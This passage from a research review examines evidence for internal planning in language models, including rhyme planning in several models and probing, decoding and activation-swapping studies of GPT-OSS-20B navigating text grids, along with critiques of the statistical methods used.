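Probes could read rhyme information at the line break in all three models, but only Gemma-3 27B used it. Qwen3 32B and Llama-3 70B still took the rhyme from the earlier word. Anyone with only the probe results would have concluded that all three had a plan. Size does not explain the difference, since the Llama model is the largest. The experiment used only five pairs of poems, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance, and Maar and colleagues found the same exception with a different method.

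Even Gemma-3 27B may not have selected a particular word by the line break. Ma and Rui traced most of the effect to five attention heads that copy the rhyme sound from the line's last word to the line break. Many words share that sound, so copying it only narrows the possible endings. The "rabbit" and "habit" features in Claude are better evidence of a plan because they stood for particular words.

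Maar and colleagues tested whether the rhyme shapes the words before it. They removed the last word of a model's second line, hid the first line, and had the model complete what was left. If the remaining words already lead to a rhyme, the model should often supply a rhyming word without seeing the line it must rhyme with. All 23 models did so more often than chance, and lines written under a changed rhyme led to the new rhyme about as well. When the rhyme was changed, for instance, Gemma 2 9B replaced "Soaring above where true joy will sing" with "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

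Hanna and Ameisen got a mostly negative result with Qwen-3 models, some of which were also among the 23. At the end of the first line, they weakened the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for another. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, but the words they wrote before it did not make it more likely. With the new rhyme still strengthened, the models produced it as often after the original wording as after the new wording. The researchers also traced the computation and found that the models usually wrote most of the line with little planning, then retrieved the rhyme from the first line near the end.

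Differences in method may explain some of this disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen's rules for finding rhyme features missed many of them, whereas averaging whole activations leaves little out. They also kept strengthening the new rhyme while they tested the wording, which could hide a weak effect of the wording. Both results are also compatible with plans that cover only a few words. For example, "bathed in a golden" leads to "light" whatever came before it. In the 14-billion-parameter model, Hanna and Ameisen occasionally found features for a specific upcoming word, such as "night" just before the model wrote "in the night".

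How far ahead a model prepares also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information a model's activations before its first output token contain about the tokens that follow. For text generated by formal grammars, the activations mostly contained information about the first few tokens. When the model had to find a path, they contained comparatively more information about later steps. Mazes may therefore be better than poems for finding long internal plans in language models. However, this kind of measure, like a probe, detects information whether or not the model uses it.

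### What the tools can do now

None of these methods fully explains how a large model chooses its words. Lindsey and colleagues estimated in 2025 that their tracing method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published were successes. Their second network reproduces the original imperfectly and leaves out how the attention heads select which earlier words to draw on, the step that matters most if a model retrieves its rhyme late. According to Maar and colleagues, training such a network takes days on a powerful processor even for a modest model, and researchers must repeat this for each new model.

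In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the leader of one research team describes a shift to a more pragmatic approach based on testable tasks relevant to safety problems in today's models.

Other tools try to turn activations into text. Hanna and Ameisen describe a study in which Pochinkov used one, Patchscopes, to try to read the topic of a paragraph from a model's activations just before the model began to write it. Such tools could make it quicker to find candidate plans, because researchers wouldn't have to guess which word to probe for. If a tool produced "ends with rabbit" at a line break, researchers would still need to change those activations and check the ending, because that information might not affect it. In the Llama and Qwen models that Ma and Rui studied, a correct description of the coming rhyme at the line break would have described information that had almost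 no effect there.

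## One language model tested from outside and from inside

Researchers have usually tested either how a language model navigates a maze or what can be decoded from its activations. Arghal and colleagues did both with GPT-OSS-20B. They recorded its moves through text grids, then tried to decode its representation of the grid and its next ten moves from its activations.

### Walking the grids

The grids measured 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 squares on a side and had one of six levels of wall density, from open rooms to mazes without loops. The researchers made ten random grids for each of the 30 combinations of size and density, and the model attempted each grid ten times. Before every move it received the whole grid and wrote some reasoning. A run failed if it took more than 1.5 times as many moves as the shortest route. In a maze without loops, the model has to undo every step in the wrong direction,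 so a run could succeed only if at most one in six of its moves was such a step.

The researchers used A* to find which moves lay on a shortest route, and counted those as correct. The model's share of correct moves fell from 97.3 per cent on the smallest grids to 78.7 per cent on the largest, and from 100 per cent in open rooms to 66.6 per cent in mazes. The perfect score in open rooms is no evidence of planning, because any move towards the goal is correct there. In the corridor of a maze, an agent that chose at random between the two exits would be correct half the time, so the model did better than chance but was far from reliable. The researchers used the model's "low" reasoning setting, because otherwise it did not finish reasoning about large, dense grids even with 10,000 tokens.

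In *Introducing Project Telos*, a post about their first experiments, Arghal, Chen and colleagues describe the agent as memoryless because they asked for its move at each square separately. In one grid, its moves at two neighbouring squares pointed at each other, so an agent following them would have gone back and forth forever. The prompt in the later study also contains only the current grid, so the model chooses every move as if it were its first in a maze it has never seen. The post lists inserted walls and moved goals among the planned tests, but even these would not give this agent the kind of detour task that rats face, because it has no habit to hold back and no earlier plan to replace.

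A test with part of the grid hidden would be closer to a detour task, since the agent would have to discover a block and remember it. Arghal and colleagues tried this, giving the model its past moves and the full conversation. It ran into walls, retraced its steps needlessly and headed for dead ends it had already seen. A higher reasoning setting did not help. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a frontier model at the time, also went back to known dead ends. In their written reasoning, the models considered almost only the next step from the current square. The researchers left further study of this version to future work.

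### Exchanging start and goal

The researchers also made four variants of each of the 300 grids by reflecting it, rotating it by 90 degrees, swapping its rows and columns, or swapping start and goal. They compared the model's performance on each grid and its variants using a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether the differences within pairs lean in one direction. None of the differences was significant. When start and goal were swapped, the p-value was 0.391 for reaching the goal and 0.179 for the share of right moves. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model navigates by information relevant to the task rather than by incidental features of a layout.

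In *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation Under Partial Observability* (2026), language models in text grids showed a consistent bias towards moving up and right, though most reasoning models showed it less. The comparison of averages could miss even a strong bias of this kind. For example, an agent might make only correct moves when the goal is above it, but 60 per cent correct moves when the goal is below. Exchanging start and goal would lower its score by 40 points on the first kind of grid and raise it by 40 on the second. If a program places starts and goals at random, both kinds are equally common and the changes cancel out. The signed-rank test would then find no difference, although the exchange had a large effect on every grid.

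Researchers could detect this bias by scoring upward and downward trips separately. They could also ignore the sign of each change and check whether the changes are larger than those between repeated runs on the same grid.

An experiment with GPT-4o shows that an average can hide the effect of direction. In *Thinking Forward and Backward*, Ren, Ichter and Majumdar (2024) asked the model for the shortest path between two numbered points in a network and gave it up to six attempts. In one set of 200 problems with two-way links, it solved 82.5 per cent of the originals and 84.5 per cent after the start and goal were swapped. In another set, the figures were 89.5 and 88.0 per cent. Yet in a given direction, the model generally succeeded more often on problems where breadth-first search in that direction needed fewer steps. The same analysis would make swapping the start and goal more informative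 for GPT-OSS-20B. If its errors increased on the pairs where the new start requires more search, that would be some evidence of search, although those grids might be harder for other reasons.

A non-significant difference would not prove equal performance anyway, because a small enough test cannot detect any difference, as *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) explains. To support a claim of equivalence, researchers choose in advance the largest difference they are willing to ignore, for example ten percentage points. They call the two conditions equivalent only if two one-sided tests both succeed, one rejecting a true difference of −10 points or lower and the other rejecting one of +10 or higher. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, used this margin, and all 12 models that scored high enough to be compared passed. For four of them, an ordinary test on matched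 puzzles also found a significant difference between the languages, but it was never more than 4.8 points.

Arghal and colleagues report p-values and effect sizes but no margin of this kind, so a modest effect remains possible. Their 300 pairs also include 50 grids without walls, where the agent made no mistakes on the originals and the exchange was very unlikely to affect its performance.

The model can treat each exchanged grid as a new maze, so the test is best read as a check that the model does about as well on 300 more mazes. Both an agent that searches and one that tries two corridors would pass it.

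### A key with no door

In a different kind of grid, a locked door blocked the way and the agent first had to fetch a key. It reached the goal in all 100 runs, and 98.7 per cent of its moves were right. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the agent still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its moves off the shortest route went towards the key. In a third grid with two equally short routes, the agent took the one with a useless key 67.3 per cent of the time. It reached the goal slightly less often with that key present (71.4 per cent against 75.5), but a difference this small could easily be chance.

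Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned from text about games that keys are worth collecting. But the model might also have fetched the key because the prompt made it seem important. The prompt includes instructions that keys unlock doors and that the model must pick up the key before it can open a door, with emphasis on the second point. Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by leaving out those instructions, or by replacing the key with an object that has no role in games.

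Either way, the agent reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of runs in the grid with a key and no door, so its detours for the key are not evidence that it could not find its way. Because of these detours, an observer who expects the agent to take the shortest route will sometimes be wrong for reasons unrelated to walls.

### The decoded map

To look for an internal map, Arghal and colleagues recorded the model's activations at three formatting tokens at the end of the prompt, before it wrote any reasoning. A probe used these activations and a square's coordinates to classify the square as agent, goal, wall, open or padding (for positions outside a smaller grid). A non-linear probe, a small network with 1,024 hidden units, classified 69 to 75 per cent of squares correctly, depending on grid size. The researchers report 20 to 39 per cent for a linear probe, and interpret the gap as a sign that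 the model stores its map in a non-linear form.

The linear probe could not have drawn the map in any case. Its score for label k at the square (x, y) is

score_k(x, y) = w_k · g + u_k x + v_k y + c_k

where g is the list of activations and the other letters are learned weights. The activations add the same amount to a label's score at every square, and the coordinates add a steady slope. Five scores of this form can only divide the grid into at most five solid regions, one for each label. Scattered walls are impossible to draw this way, however the network stores them. A separate linear probe for each square would be a fairer test.

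The non-linear probe was right on 72 per cent of squares, whereas a fixed drawing with walls round the edge and open squares everywhere else would be right on about 86 per cent. In the prompt's examples, a solid wall surrounds the grid, and on a 7-by-7 grid that wall takes up 24 of the 49 squares. The probe's scores for the individual labels imply that about 29 squares are walls on average, so the fixed drawing would be right on about 42 squares.

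This comparison is a little unfair to the probe, because the researchers trained it on equal numbers of each label so that it would learn to find the agent and the goal, both of which the fixed drawing misses. The probe's best guesses for their positions were less than two moves off on average, even on the largest grids, where two random squares inside the outer wall are almost nine moves apart. The activations therefore contain the rough positions of the agent and the goal. There is much weaker evidence that they contain the inner walls, which determine the detour.

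A probe for the length of the shortest route has a similar limitation. Its average error was about three moves, and it explained between 36 and 47 per cent of the variation in length. Straight-line distance might account for much of the probe's accuracy, since routes to distant goals tend to be long. Testing the probe on grids with the same straight-line distance but different detours would show whether the model also represents the effect of the walls.

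### Mistakes that fit the map

Arghal and colleagues next asked whether the model's wrong moves would have been correct if the decoded map were accurate. On average across grid sizes, 58 per cent would have been. The table gives the results by wall density.

| Wall density | Moves right on the true grid | Moves right on the decoded map | Wrong moves that are right on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
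| 0.0 | 100.0% | 94.6% | None to explain |
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| 1.0 | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

The researchers infer that many failures come from the model having a mistaken picture of the grid rather than failing to pursue the goal. This reasonably explains some errors, and behaviour alone could not have suggested which ones. But the decoded map explains least in the mazes, where the model makes the most mistakes and finding a route takes the most planning.

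The reverse comparison also weakens the inference. On 7-by-7 grids, 87 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right on the true one. Together with the overall scores, this implies that about nine per cent of all moves on these grids fit only the true map and about one per cent fit only the decoded map. On 15-by-15 grids, both figures are about 13 per cent. If the decoded map exactly matched the model's beliefs, the model's moves on small grids would fit the true map better than they fit those beliefs. It is more likely that the model has better information than the probe recovers.

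Some wrong moves will also fit an inaccurate map by chance. When the goal lies diagonally across open ground, two of the four moves lead closer to it, so a small shift in the goal's position can easily turn a wrong move into a right one. To control for this, researchers could randomly shift the true positions of the agent and goal by as much as the probe usually errs, then count how many mistakes the shifted maps explain. The decoded map would be evidence about the model's beliefs only to the extent that it explains more mistakes than the shifted maps do.

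Arghal and colleagues also compared the moves with the three, five or ten most likely positions for agent and goal, and found that the moves fit these better than they fit the true grid. They suggest that the model plans under uncertainty about where things are. But if a move has to suit only one of the candidate positions, adding candidates can never lower the score. For example, if two candidate goals are on opposite sides of the agent, almost any move suits one of them.

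### Decoding the next ten moves

To look for plans, the researchers trained a larger decoder on 3,000 runs to predict the model's next ten moves, and tested it on 300 others. It predicted all ten moves at once, so later predictions could not build on earlier ones. The best version, which had two layers, predicted the first move correctly 41.5 per cent of the time from activations before the written reasoning and 66.5 per cent from activations after it. From the earlier activations, it predicted all of the first five moves correctly in 7.3 per cent of runs.

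Random guessing among four directions gets N moves right with probability 0.25ᴺ, which is about 0.1 per cent for five moves. The decoder did about 75 times better. But routes often continue straight on, and a decoder could exploit this without reading a plan. If it predicts the first move with probability p and then repeats it, and the agent continues in the same direction with probability q at each step, the chance of getting N moves right is

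p · qᴺ⁻¹

With p = 0.415 and q = 0.65, this gives 7.4 per cent for five moves and 3.1 per cent for seven. The decoder scored 7.3 and 3.8 per cent. A ten-move route with three turns continues straight at six of its nine chances to turn, or 67 per cent, so q = 0.65 is plausible. Predicting all the moves at once does not prevent this shortcut, since the decoder can read the same direction from the activations for every move.

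The first move may not require a plan either. A decoder given only the rough direction of the goal can often narrow the choice to two moves, which would be enough to score around 40 per cent. Arghal and colleagues have published the runs, activations and trained probes, so other researchers can count the turns and calculate these stricter baselines.

The decoder may also miss plans that exist. By the end of its written reasoning, the model gives almost all its probability to a single move, yet the decoder identified that move only two times out of three. A low decoder score for five moves is therefore weak evidence that the model has no plan of that length.

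Arghal and colleagues see a trade-off. Activations after reasoning were better for predicting up to four moves, but those before reasoning were better from the fifth move onwards. The accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75 to 60 per cent after reasoning. They suggest that reasoning shifts the model from the wider layout towards its next action. The map result fits this idea, but 7.3 per cent of 300 runs is only 22 runs, so the switch at the fifth move needs testing on more runs.

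### Swapping activations between grids

The researchers also tested whether changing the model's activations changed its move. They used pairs of 7-by-7 grids in which the agent or the goal was in a different place and no move was right in both, and replaced activations from one grid with those from the other. Replacing activations in a single layer never changed the move in 456 runs. Replacing them in all layers together did change it, if the researchers did so at the grid's tokens or at the token just before the answer. In a control where the same move was right in both grids, the model kept to that move in all 144 runs.

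Replacing the activations in every layer at the grid's tokens is almost the same as giving the model a different grid. Doing so just before the answer copies in the move already chosen in the other run. Neither test shows how the model gets from the layout to the move. The negative results for single layers are also hard to interpret, because the original information can remain in other layers or in the written reasoning.

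Bush and colleagues changed the plan they decoded from their Sokoban network and so sent it down the longer route. The experiment on GPT-OSS-20B did not change the decoded plan, so that plan may have no effect on the model's moves, as with the rhymes that can be decoded at the line break in some of the larger language models.

### Where the model might be searching

The behavioural tests show how well the agent does and what distracts it. The probes show that it has rough positions for itself and the goal before it writes anything, and they may explain some of its mistakes. Most of the results from both are consistent with an agent that heads for the goal and sidesteps nearby walls. Such an agent would need only rough positions, and it would do perfectly in open rooms, worse in mazes, and equally well on average when the start and goal are swapped.

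The results would also fit a search in the written reasoning. The activations before the text would then contain little of the plan, and those after it would mainly contain the chosen move, which is roughly what the decoder recovered. Arghal and colleagues did not check the reasoning in the main experiment for routes that the model tried and rejected. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes a grid-world study that can address this more directly, because it tests how altering a model's reasoning text and altering its activations affect the model's actions.

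Researchers could distinguish these possibilities with pairs of mazes that differ by a single wall far from the agent. The goal stays in place, but the wall closes one route and makes the opposite first move correct. An agent that heads straight for the goal makes the same first move in both mazes. If GPT-OSS-20B changes its first move only when it can write out its reasoning, it is probably searching in the text. If it also does so without writing, it must be using information about the distant wall internally, and researchers could look for the activations that carry this information to the choice of move. Even then, the model might have learned a rule that maps layouts to moves instead of searching.

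A harder version would hide the wall until the agent came near it. The format of *Represented but Not Used* (2026), a study of the gap between the values a model represents and the moves it makes, would suit this. The model moves through a partly hidden grid, and the prompt includes an updated record of the squares it has found to be open or blocked. If the model then failed to go back from a dead end, forgetting would be a less likely explanation.

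The answer for GPT-OSS-20B may not apply to other models. Baumgartner, Spens and colleagues (2025) trained networks with GPT-2's design on grids, some on random walks and others on shortest routes, and found that the two groups learned fundamentally different algorithms. The networks trained on random walks developed a robust, map-like representation of space. Even networks of the same design may therefore need separate tests if they were trained on different kinds of routes.
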